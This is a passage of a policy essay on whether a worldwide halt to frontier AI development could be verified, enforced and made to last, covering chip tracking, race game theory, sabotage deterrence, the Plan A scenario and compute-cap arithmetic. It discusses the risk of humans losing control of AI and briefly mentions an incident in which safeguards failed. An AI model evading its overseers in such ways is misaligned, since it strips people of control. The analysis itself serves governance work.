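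To tell the difference, inspectors would need some access to what the models were writing. Baker and colleagues' secure computers could help by running agreed tests on a company's records and showing inspectors only whether it had passed. Barnett and colleagues list a simpler measure, making developers write a ban on such research into the rules they train their models to follow. They see no technological hurdle to this, but it would do nothing about published models, which anyone can retrain to ignore the ban.

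A worldwide halt that started now would therefore have to cover some inference. The most practical way might be to stop AI companies from using large groups of agents for AI research, let ordinary customers keep using AI, and put inspectors inside the few companies that have the best models.

### The American rule on remote access

A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is a small test of whether a government can track who uses chips as well as who owns them. Chinese companies had been unable to buy the best American chips freely because of export controls, but they could rent them in other countries. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security, the export-control agency, had advised that providing computing power wasn't an export. Before the rule appeared, the Institute for Progress expected the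 capacity China rents abroad to grow from 1 million to 2.8 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027.

Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know will give a company based in China or another restricted country more than a set amount of computing power. The threshold is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres that share work count as one. The rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad if their use changes, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Companies that already provide this much access have 90 days to get a licence. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) says a data centre can't avoid the rule by having somebody else train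 the model and then supply it to the Chinese company.

Suppliers have to ask data centres about their customers. If a data centre refuses to answer, the government presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). This is a sensible rule, and a worldwide agreement could copy it.

As a way to enforce a halt, though, the rule is far too weak. Its threshold is about 47 times the size at which MIRI's draft would require monitoring, and 750 H100s could reach the draft's top training limit in just over two weeks. The rule also applies only to companies from certain countries and exempts commercial recommender systems. It depends on paperwork, and nobody inspects the chips to see what they are doing. A company could evade it by renting from several unconnected data centres or through an intermediary.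 The Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) describes suspicions that Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese companies, diverted advanced Nvidia chips to China.

The courts may also strike down the rule. WilmerHale notes that the bureau had supported a bill on remote access, apparently because it thought it could not regulate such access without a change in the law. The United States has not been consistently strict, either. In January, the same bureau had stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to export chips such as the Nvidia H200 to China, and began to consider applications case by case, according to Baker McKenzie (2026).

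Remote access would be easier to manage under MIRI's draft, because inspectors would monitor the chips themselves and it would matter much less who was renting them. But every country with large data centres would have to take part. Malaysia has said its data centres will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, the records inspectors would want first.

### Stopping a violation

Most early evidence of cheating, such as a missing crate of chips or a power reading that doesn't match a declaration, would be ambiguous. Baker and colleagues suggest first asking for clarification, then moving to a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, a temporary pause of the suspect chips or partial penalties. For a confirmed violation, Scher and colleagues propose starting with diplomacy and sanctions, possibly followed by sabotage or other disruption of the project.

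Under the draft, an Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would have to approve inspections of suspected sites by consensus, so it seems either country could refuse an inspection of its own territory. Baker and colleagues point out that verifiers could presume a violation from such a refusal, as they do with nuclear weapons. Each country would also keep gathering its own intelligence.

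Monitoring might not help much if a country broke the agreement openly. A declared site with 100,000 H100-equivalents could pass the top limit in three hours and complete a run a hundred times larger in 12 days. Inspectors would know on the first day, but sanctions take much longer to have any effect. Chips that need permission to run could remove this delay, but they aren't ready.

Destroying the world's AI chips and dismantling the supply chain would solve the problem of speed. Scher and colleagues think a country might then take a decade or more to build what it needed. Their proposal keeps the chips so that people can keep using existing AI, and they are optimistic that good verification and a real willingness to enforce the agreement would be enough.

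Governments could gain time in less drastic ways. They could switch off the largest sites and let inspectors confirm that they stay off, which the draft already requires wherever inspectors can't verify what the chips are doing. They could also spread the chips still in use across sites of a few thousand each, with slow cables inside each site. A country that wanted to break out would then have to move or rewire its chips in front of inspectors before it could train at full speed, which could take weeks. Smaller sites would take more work to inspect, but the extra work is probably worth it because large sites are the quickest to misuse.

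## What would make a halt credible to rival companies and states?

A company that stops alone gives up its lead and may prevent nothing, so it needs reason to believe its rivals will stop too. In June 2026, Anthropic said a meaningful slowdown would require several well-funded companies at or near the frontier, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions, with each able to check that the others had stopped. Anthropic expects it would then slow down or pause as well.

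For now, Anthropic gives up little by making this promise, because nobody can meet its condition. If every frontier company made the same promise, they could all continue development indefinitely without breaking it.

Anthropic cites the INF Treaty as evidence that such checks are possible. Under the treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate-range missiles and inspected each other's sites. Anthropic adds that arrangements like this took decades to build. *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI*, from the American think tank the Council on Foreign Relations, calls the proposal an extremely complex form of arms control.

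### Two kinds of race

Suppose two countries can each halt or race towards superintelligence. A country scores 100 if it gets there first and controls what it has built, and 20 if its rival does. If the winner loses control, both score 0. If both countries halt, each scores 60, and if both race, each is equally likely to win. These numbers are only an illustration. The table gives a country's average score, depending on how likely the winner is to keep control:

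| The country | Its rival | 90% chance of control | 30% chance of control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Halts | Halts | 60 | 60 |
| Races | Halts | 90 | 30 |
| Races | Races | 54 | 18 |
| Halts | Races | 18 | 6 |

With a 90% chance of control, the country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. The rival reasons the same way, so both race and score 54, although both could have scored 60 by halting. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Goodwill won't fix it, because each country would gain by breaking a halt even if it trusted the other completely.

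With a 30% chance of control, racing against a country that has halted scores only 30, half of what both get from a joint halt. Neither country wants to break a halt that the other is keeping, but neither wants to halt alone. This is an assurance game, in which each country just needs enough confidence in the other. With these scores, the required confidence rises quickly:

| Chance that the winner keeps control | How sure a country must be that its rival will halt |
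| --- | --- |
| 10% | 7% |
| 30% | 29% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 55% | 81% |
| 60% or more | No assurance is enough |

Governments act on how likely they think it is that the winner of an AI race would stay in control of the AI, and two governments may disagree. If one thinks the winner would almost certainly stay in control, it will race, and the other will race too because it expects this. President Trump has written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which makes sense only if the winner stays in control.

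Leaders are misjudging the risks of an AI race, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). Two of the dangers it describes, being overtaken and starting a war, are familiar from earlier arms races. The third, people losing control of the AI altogether, is new, and the paper predicts that policymakers without concrete evidence of it will dismiss it as science fiction. Clear evidence that control is difficult would therefore make a halt easier to agree on. Progress in alignment could make a halt harder to agree on, because winning would look safer, though it would also make a race less dangerous.

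The example leaves out that competition may itself make control less likely. If a two-sided race cut the chance of control to less than a third of what a lone developer would have, a country would do better to halt even while its rival raced.

### How competition reduces safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this effect as a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

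Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. All n teams then choose the same safety level, s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But the cut also adds risk in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The teams stop cutting when the expected gain equals the expected loss, which happens at s = μ/(en), or at full safety if that formula gives more than 1. With five teams, full enmity (e = 1) and μ = 2, s is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%.

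The formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 2:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capabilities | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity make things worse here, and so, surprisingly, does more information. A team that knows it is only slightly ahead has a strong reason to cut corners, while a team that doesn't know where it stands is more cautious.

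This is awkward for a halt, which depends on rivals knowing a good deal about each other. But the model deals with knowledge of how capable a rival is, and a halt mainly requires knowing whether the rival has stopped. Inspectors could report that a data centre is idle without revealing how good the owner's last AI system was. Armstrong and colleagues also concede that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

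The model doesn't include an option to stop and treats the race as a single event, so it doesn't show whether a halt would last. It does suggest that companies should agree to a halt early, before they can see who is about to win.

### When cheating doesn't pay

Suppose a country that breaks a halt gains G if it isn't caught and loses L if it is, and the chance of being caught is p. It does better to comply when pL is greater than (1 − p)G, which is when p is greater than G/(G + L). If G is 100 and L is 50, the chance of being caught must be more than two-thirds.

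| Loss if caught | Chance of being caught needed to deter cheating |
| --- | --- |
| 25 | 80% |
| 50 | 67% |
| 100 | 50% |
| 150 | 40% |
| 400 | 20% |

If inspectors had only a 40% chance of finding a secret site, the penalty needed to deter cheating would be more than one and a half times the gain from cheating undetected. A penalty that large would be hard to impose when the gain might be lasting dominance over every other country.

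Reducing the prize would also help. If the cheat thought it had only a 30% chance of controlling what it built, and valued a disaster at zero rather than as a loss, G would fall to 30 and a 37.5% chance of being caught would be enough to deter it. The prize is also smaller if rivals could soon steal or copy the result.

The formula holds only if the others can still punish a cheat once they have caught it. A country that already controls a superintelligence may be impossible to punish, which would make L zero. So the others must be able to detect a breach and respond to it within the breakout time, and p should count only the breaches they discover early enough to do so. If they would eventually discover 90% of breaches but only half of those in time, p is 45%, well below two-thirds.

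Economic sanctions would be too slow for the largest declared sites, where a breakout might take less than two weeks.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Sabotage could be faster. In 2025, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Wildeford explains in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that they modelled it on nuclear deterrence. If one country tried to build superintelligence, a rival would disable the project. The rival might first secretly corrupt the training run, then openly attack the data centre's power or cooling, and bomb the building only as a last resort. Neither country would try to build superintelligence because each would expect this response.

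A successful attack would take away what the cheat stood to gain, so being able to punish the cheat later would matter less. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) see another advantage in deterrence, that it slows both sides, whereas a country in a race speeds up its own development while trying to slow its rival's.

Barnett and Scher say that to be believable, though, the threat needs clear red lines that the other side can monitor, the ability to carry out an attack, and leaders willing to order one. Security at AI companies also has to fall within a narrow range, strong enough to keep terrorists and criminals from stealing the models but weak enough for a rival government to see what is going on and interfere. If companies followed Christiano's advice to secure their weights and research secrets before going further, sabotage would be harder.

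MIRI's *Refining MAIM* questions whether the red lines are clear, whether anyone could monitor them, and whether sabotage would reliably stop progress. A developer with spare copies of its weights could resume after an attack, so the attacker might have to strike repeatedly. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) also argues that monitoring would be hard, because satellites can show that a rival has a big data centre but not how close its models are to superintelligence. Even METR, with Anthropic's cooperation, could only roughly estimate the company's pace, and foreign spies would probably know less.

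States may also be unwilling to attack a rival to enforce a halt. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. They think war would be more likely if the rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion, but then the threat would become believable only when little time was left to carry it out. Better defences against hacking could make matters worse because, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn, they might leave missiles as the only option.

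In reply to the critics, AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* argues that the tension comes from building superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. That is probably right, since a frightened government might attack a rival's data centres whether or not it had announced a doctrine. Agreed red lines could also make a mistaken attack less likely. But a halt enforced mainly by sabotage would depend on governments having good intelligence and staying calm in a crisis.

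### The deal in "Plan A"

The most detailed proposal for a negotiated deal is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a forecast. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to control AI development together, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

In the Plan A scenario, each of the two countries assumes that the other will cheat if it can. They first take joint control of the supply of new chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario. They then trace existing chips through customer records and move them to data centres that each side can audit. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion.

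That decade is the plan's breakout time, and it is much longer than some other calculations would suggest. Based on estimates of China's current chip stock, 1.5% of it is about 54,000 H100-equivalents, which could finish a training run a hundred times above the limit in MIRI's draft in about three weeks. Both results can be right only if a dangerous system needs far more than one such run.

*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes a plan in which two countries declare their chips, then stop all new training while they negotiate. Training then resumes under a joint limit on capabilities. Companies have to publish their algorithms, but not their weights, so that everyone can see what the others are trying and object to it.

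In the scenario, China and America enforce the deal by each putting their new data centres where the other could easily seize or destroy them. China's are in Canada and America's are in Mongolia. The chips also need regular permission from the other side to keep running. This arrangement is called Mutually Assured Compute Destruction, because both countries lose their new data centres if the deal collapses.

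Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* is broadly sympathetic to Plan A but finds a serious weakness in it. Under the plan, software progress pauses in about 2030, while the world's stock of chips grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as many chips make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. The breakout time for a country that openly breaks the deal keeps shrinking, so detection and response have to get faster every year.

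A country might also decide not to respond to a breach. In nuclear deterrence, each side holds back because it fears retaliation. Here, the same fear would discourage China from destroying America's data centres if America cheated, because China would lose its own. China might also end up further behind. Forethought estimates that it would have more than half as much computing power as America before the destruction and about a tenth as much after it, because older chips in storage would survive and most of those are American. The chip factories and AI-run industry would also have to be destroyed, or the country that cheated could quickly rebuild.

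Forethought suggests that, as the stock of chips grows, AI systems could automatically bomb the data centres when they detect a violation, without human approval. This would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could wreck both economies. A better suggestion is to begin by limiting chips and letting software improve slowly. That keeps the breakout time longer, and governments could still add chips later but would find it very hard to destroy trillions of dollars' worth of them. However, better software can leak to secret projects.

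Other critics think the deal would fail earlier. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the deal has no procedure for settling disputes. In one episode of the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that learns on the job, which Chinese regulators think is fine and American regulators want to ban. The two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other until Xi gives in. A government would want a better procedure before putting much of its economy at a rival's mercy. Governments would also have no signal as clear as a missile on a radar screen, and would have to rely on experts who disagree. One of the scenario's authors replies that transparency and mutual vulnerability would still be better than no deal, and invites suggestions for a better procedure.

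The lack of an agreed procedure for handling ambiguous evidence matters a lot, because *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the scenario's authors, ranks a breakdown of the deal as a bigger risk than secret projects. Such a procedure would probably do more to prevent a breakdown than finding the last 1.5% of the chips.

### Would a halt favour China?

The usual political objection to a halt is that authoritarian states would take the lead. Amodei wrote in September that if democracies don't build powerful AI, they may leave it to authoritarian powers, though in the same essay he proposes trying to coordinate with those powers. Forethought fears that if China won decisively, a single dictator could end up ruling the world.

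The objection that rivals would catch up is strong against a halt that only American companies observe. In a May report summarised by Fudan University, Anthropic warned that Chinese companies could narrow the gap with American ones to a few months by exploiting loopholes in export controls, renting chips abroad and training on the outputs of American models. An American halt would make it easier for them to catch up.

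Some of the people who make this argument have profited from it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how Palantir and Scale AI urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China, and won large defence contracts in the same period. Their financial interest is a reason to look for other evidence that China is racing, though it doesn't make them wrong.

The evidence on whether China is racing to superintelligence is mixed. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet seem set on doing so. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* says that leading Chinese developers think less about human-level AI, and that China treats AI as a means to economic strength. The September road map to recursive self-improvement, by researchers at ByteDance and elsewhere in China, suggests otherwise. An American effort to win the race would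 give China more reason to join it.

A halt that both America and China kept could still favor one of them. If it froze both where they are, America would keep its lead, and China might see the deal as containment. If it let China catch up, as Plan A does, Washington might refuse. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that verification can't settle this, because the dispute is about how much power each country ends up with. The AI Futures Project expects China to accept a deal because it is behind and falling further back. But *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that China leads in areas including batteries, electricity and industrial robots, and may not believe that being about eight months behind in AI will ruin it.

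Each government only has to prefer the terms of a halt to a race. A government that thought the winner would probably lose control of its AI should accept quite a bad deal, while one that expected to win safely would accept hardly any deal.

### What governments did in 2026

The first official talks on AI between the United States and China, in Geneva in 2024, achieved little. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) explains that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted America to lift its export controls. Trading chips for safety promises would give China more computing power to use if it later broke those promises. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (July 2026), Sheehan recommended a more modest approach called "AI safety in parallel".

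On 21 September, twenty-two political leaders issued "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", launched by Finland's president and Norway's prime minister. The leaders ask companies to accept mandatory testing and independent evaluation. They also ask UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when AI crosses certain thresholds. The call isn't binding and doesn't define the thresholds, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

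The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign the joint statement in which more than 20 countries called for binding safety measures on frontier AI, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *20多国发联合声明 吁对前沿AI设具约束力安全措施*. The signatories can't bring about a halt without the United States and China, but they have some leverage because the Netherlands signed and could withhold ASML's chip-making machines.

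A UN scientific panel reported the same day that the Hugging Face incident showed traditional safeguards failing, though the panel didn't predict a serious loss of control. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, blamed the company's management for the incident, not the AI agents. If other American officials also attribute such incidents to bad management, they will probably remain confident that a well-run company could win the race safely.

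The next day, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would have nothing to do with any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, as Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called for "responsible pacing" and compared the task to managing nuclear weapons in the Cold War, according to ITWeb's *UN chief warns about ‘killer robots’ amid AI debate*.

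Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Amodei asked for international safety standards at the Security Council on 23 September. The White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, opposed a global regulator and wanted countries to share best practices instead. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cooperation across borders. The article also reports that Xi, in talks with Trump at the White House a day later, said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

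China sounded readier than America for an international agreement. But such statements are easy to make, and Fu did not offer to stop any Chinese company's training or let in inspectors.

The two governments made some progress. After the September meeting, Washington announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported. In Shenzhen in November, Trump said the two leaders had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). An incident channel could help during a halt by letting the governments quickly ask each other about ambiguous signs of cheating.

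### Conditions for a credible halt

These are the main conditions for a halt that rivals could believe in, and how far the world had met them by early December 2026:

| Condition | Status | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only a few parties have to agree | Met | The leading companies are in two countries, and very few firms make advanced chips |
| Both governments believe that the winner could lose control | Partly met | Both talk of human control, but Trump still treats AI as a race to win |
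| Frontier companies in both countries accept the same terms | Unmet | Anthropic would stop if others did, and the White House Accord covers only American companies |
| The terms say what starts a halt, what ends it and who decides | Unmet | The leaders' statement mentions thresholds without defining them |
| Each side can detect a breach | Partly met | Satellites can find large data centres but not small groups of chips |
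| Detection and response together are faster than a breakout | Unmet | Large sites could break out within days, and chips that need permission to run aren't ready |
| Cheating would cost more than it gains, and others would impose the cost | Unmet | Nobody has agreed on penalties, and threats of sabotage are hard to believe |
| Both sides can accept the balance of power a halt would leave | Unmet | Freezing America's lead puts off China, and closing the gap puts off America |
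| Governments can quickly ask each other about suspected breaches | Partly met | Washington has announced an incident channel, but a halt has never tested it |

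## How long could a halt last?

A worldwide halt would get harder to enforce each year, even if every government kept to it, because the training run it has to prevent would keep getting smaller and cheaper. As researchers find better algorithms and training data, developers need less compute to reach the same capability. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, although better data may account for much of it. Chips also get cheaper. If a halt relies on a compute cap, a legal limit on the size of training runs, the cap will eventually fail unless governments also slow the research.

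### How fast the compute requirement falls

A widely used estimate, from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), is that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates with halving times between 6 and 8 months. One is Amodei's 2025 guess of about a fourfold efficiency gain a year. Another, from *The Price of Progress* (2025), covers the cost of running models, not training them, and puts efficiency gains at about threefold a year after allowing for competition and cheaper chips.

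Some newer estimates for training are much higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites a main estimate of sixfold a year from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), but its own best guess is about tenfold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates a halving time of two months.

The estimates differ so much because the data are poor. Developers often don't publish how much compute they used, so a trend may be based on only a few models. Epoch AI mentions one that implied a 30,000-fold improvement in a year. Some statistical models also assume that all companies have equally good software at any given time, and dropping that assumption could lower the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine. None of the estimates fully captures post-training. *Efficiency vs Capability in the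 Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds that the speed of efficiency gains is also the largest source of uncertainty about whether AI progress could keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips.

Researchers disagree more deeply about where the gains come from. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), the switch from an older design to the transformer and a better balance between model size and training data could account for most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023. Both help more as training runs get bigger. In one comparison, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the older design at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extending the trend to 10²³ operations gives more than 20,000 times, or about 2.2-fold a year, but this is a very long extrapolation because the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸.

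If algorithmic gains depend on scale, a cap on training runs would last longer than the usual estimates suggest. Researchers measured past progress while frontier training runs were growing fivefold a year. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that the apparent gains would have been much smaller without that growth, which a cap would stop. Better data might still improve small training runs. Epoch AI thinks scale and data both help explain the gains, and notes that models had recently improved without much growth in training compute.

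### How long a cap would last

Suppose a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ operations to train today, and governments cap training runs at 10²⁴, the top limit in MIRI's draft agreement. If the number of operations needed halves every 8 months, it will fall a hundredfold after log₂ 100 = 6.64 halvings, or 53 months. A developer could then train the dangerous model without exceeding the cap. If a ban on research halves the rate of progress, each halving takes 16 months, and the cap prevents the training run for 106 months, almost nine years.

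This table gives the life of a cap in months for different rates of progress:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Estimate from | Cap at 1/100 of the dangerous level | Cap at 1/1,000 | Cap at 1/100, research ban halves the rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.2-fold | *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 69 | 103 | 138 |
| 2.8-fold | *Algorithmic progress in language models*, rounded to 8 months | 53 | 80 | 106 |
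| 6-fold | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 31 | 46 | 62 |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI | 24 | 36 | 48 |
| 60-fold | MIRI | 13 | 20 | 27 |

In the 8-month case, making the cap ten times stricter adds 27 months, while halving the rate of progress adds 53. *The Closing Window* concludes that governments would probably need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. If AI systems doubled the rate of progress instead, which a ban aimed at human researchers would do little to prevent, the 53 months would shrink to 27.

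Governments could keep lowering the cap, by about 65% a year in this example. But after about 93 months, a single H100 could train the dangerous model in a year, and no inspection agency could track every such chip.

Cheaper chips let more people afford a run, though it still needs the same number of operations. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* finds that a dollar has bought about 49% more computing performance each year since 2023 (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%). If the dangerous run costs $1 billion today, better algorithms alone would cut that to $10 million after 53 months, and cheaper chips would cut it further, to about $1.7 million. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research into more efficient AI chips and into new ways of making chips that inspectors couldn't track.

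### Would a cap slow research by itself?

Researchers need compute to test ideas, so capping it might also slow algorithmic progress. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that experiments mainly drive algorithmic progress. Under that assumption, slower growth in compute would slow both experiments and algorithmic progress.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 innovations behind two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the compute used in the paper that introduced each one. About half would have been possible on only 8 H100s, or with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Nine needed almost no operations, in many cases because they only made the same calculations run more efficiently. The experiments in the original transformer paper took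 about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, 1/250 of the level at which MIRI's draft would require approval.

These figures leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, so they understate the compute researchers used. The requirements are also rising, and if the trend continues, the median innovation in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s. A strict cap could then slow research considerably. Still, Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

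There is evidence that some ideas only help at scale. Under a cap, researchers could discover such an idea in a small experiment but benefit little from it. Unused ideas would accumulate, and a country that broke the halt could apply them all at once. Forethought makes this criticism of Plan A, which would let companies research and publish algorithms that regulators consider too dangerous to use.

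### Less time to respond

New chips can weaken a halt even if nobody improves the algorithms. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and one six months behind. If the second country secretly resumes development at the start of the pause, it takes 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. It takes longer than six months because much of its progress comes from copying the leader, and there is less left to copy as it catches up. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, doubling their compute every six months, so a secret project needs only 8.6 months if it starts a year into the pause and 5.7 months if it starts after two years. The visible gap between the countries stays the same throughout.

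In Gan's example, a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time is enough to deter cheating. As the time available to catch a cheat shrinks, inspectors have to work harder to maintain that chance. After 18.9 months, monitoring costs more than either country gains from the agreement. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start.

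The exact dates mean little, because Gan chose the payoffs and costs for illustration. Compute is also growing more slowly than in the model. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months. But the direction is convincing as long as countries keep adding chips. If they stopped making chips, the time to respond in Gan's model would stay constant. If the second country had as much compute as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months to catch up, and the agreement would never be workable. This is a drawback of letting China catch up in compute, even if it makes China more willing to sign.

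*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) shows that the extra chips would also make progress after a halt faster than if there had been no halt. It is hard to predict how much faster, and *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* says nobody knows whether progress after a pause would be extremely fast.

### The arithmetic of permanence

A halt can also end because a government withdraws, a war breaks out or a new leader stops enforcing it. If the enforcement system has a 1% chance of collapsing each year, its chance of surviving a century is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

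| Yearly chance of collapse | Survives 10 years | Survives 30 years | Survives 100 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 99% | 97% | 90% |
| 1% | 90% | 74% | 37% |
| 2% | 82% | 55% | 13% |
| 6.7% | 50% | 12% | 0.1% |

The last row is close to what Plan A's supporters expect. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* cites a co-author's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of breaking down or significantly degrading within ten years. That estimate includes slowdowns that degrade without breaking down, so the row is a little too pessimistic for the plan. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* points out that the START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, fell apart after thirty years.

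Some philosophers have discussed far longer delays. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* mentions William MacAskill's suggestion that humanity might spend "a million years" reflecting before taking irreversible steps. For a halt to have an even chance of lasting that long, its chance of collapsing in any given year would have to be below one in 1.4 million.

The table assumes that the yearly risk never changes, which is unlikely. If the risk started at 1% and halved every decade, as countries got used to the halt and built institutions around it, the halt would have about an 82% chance of lasting forever. If the risk doubled every decade, the halt would have less than a 4% chance of lasting fifty years. Falling compute requirements raise the risk for an AI halt, so a permanent one would need institutions that reduced the risk faster than advances in the technology raised it.

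### Nuclear tests

Past halts give some idea of what makes restraint last. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had all stopped testing nuclear weapons by early November 1958, as they began talks on a permanent ban. The halt was voluntary, with no agreed inspections or penalties, though each government could watch for fallout and earth tremors with its own instruments. At the end of 1959, President Eisenhower declared that the United States was free to resume. France, which had never joined, tested its first bomb in February 1960. On 1 September 1961, the Soviet Union resumed testing, two days after announcing that it would, and set off more than 50 bombs by the end of the year. It had probably been preparing for months. The United States resumed two weeks after the Soviet Union, ending a moratorium of 34 months.

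The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 has lasted much longer. It bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries can detect from a distance. It allows underground tests, because the two sides couldn't agree on how many inspections were needed to check for them. The three original parties have kept to the ban, although France and China never signed and continued atmospheric tests until 1974 and 1980 respectively. But the treaty did not stop weapons development, and the United States carried out more tests after 1963 than before.

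In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but it entered into force only in 1990, after they agreed on better ways to measure explosions. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions, and about 300 stations worldwide monitor for them. The treaty has not entered into force because several countries that must ratify it first, including the United States and China, have not done so. Even so, North Korea was the only country known to have carried out a nuclear test explosion between 1999 and 2025.

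### Biology

In July 1974, a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They worried that the experiments could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or genes from cancer-causing viruses. Nobody inspected laboratories, but the field was small, its members knew each other, and no violation is known. In February 1975, a conference at Asilomar in California recommended that research continue (*The Singularity Controversy, Part I*, 2016). Scientists there agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions that matched the risk. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health turned the precautions into rules for the research it funded, and it later relaxed them as the experiments proved safer than many had feared.

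In October 2014, the US government paused new funding for research that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, and asked scientists already doing such work to stop voluntarily. Officials could check grants, but the pause didn't cover private funding or other countries. The pause lasted until December 2017, when the government adopted a review process for risky proposals. In May 2025, President Trump ordered another pause.

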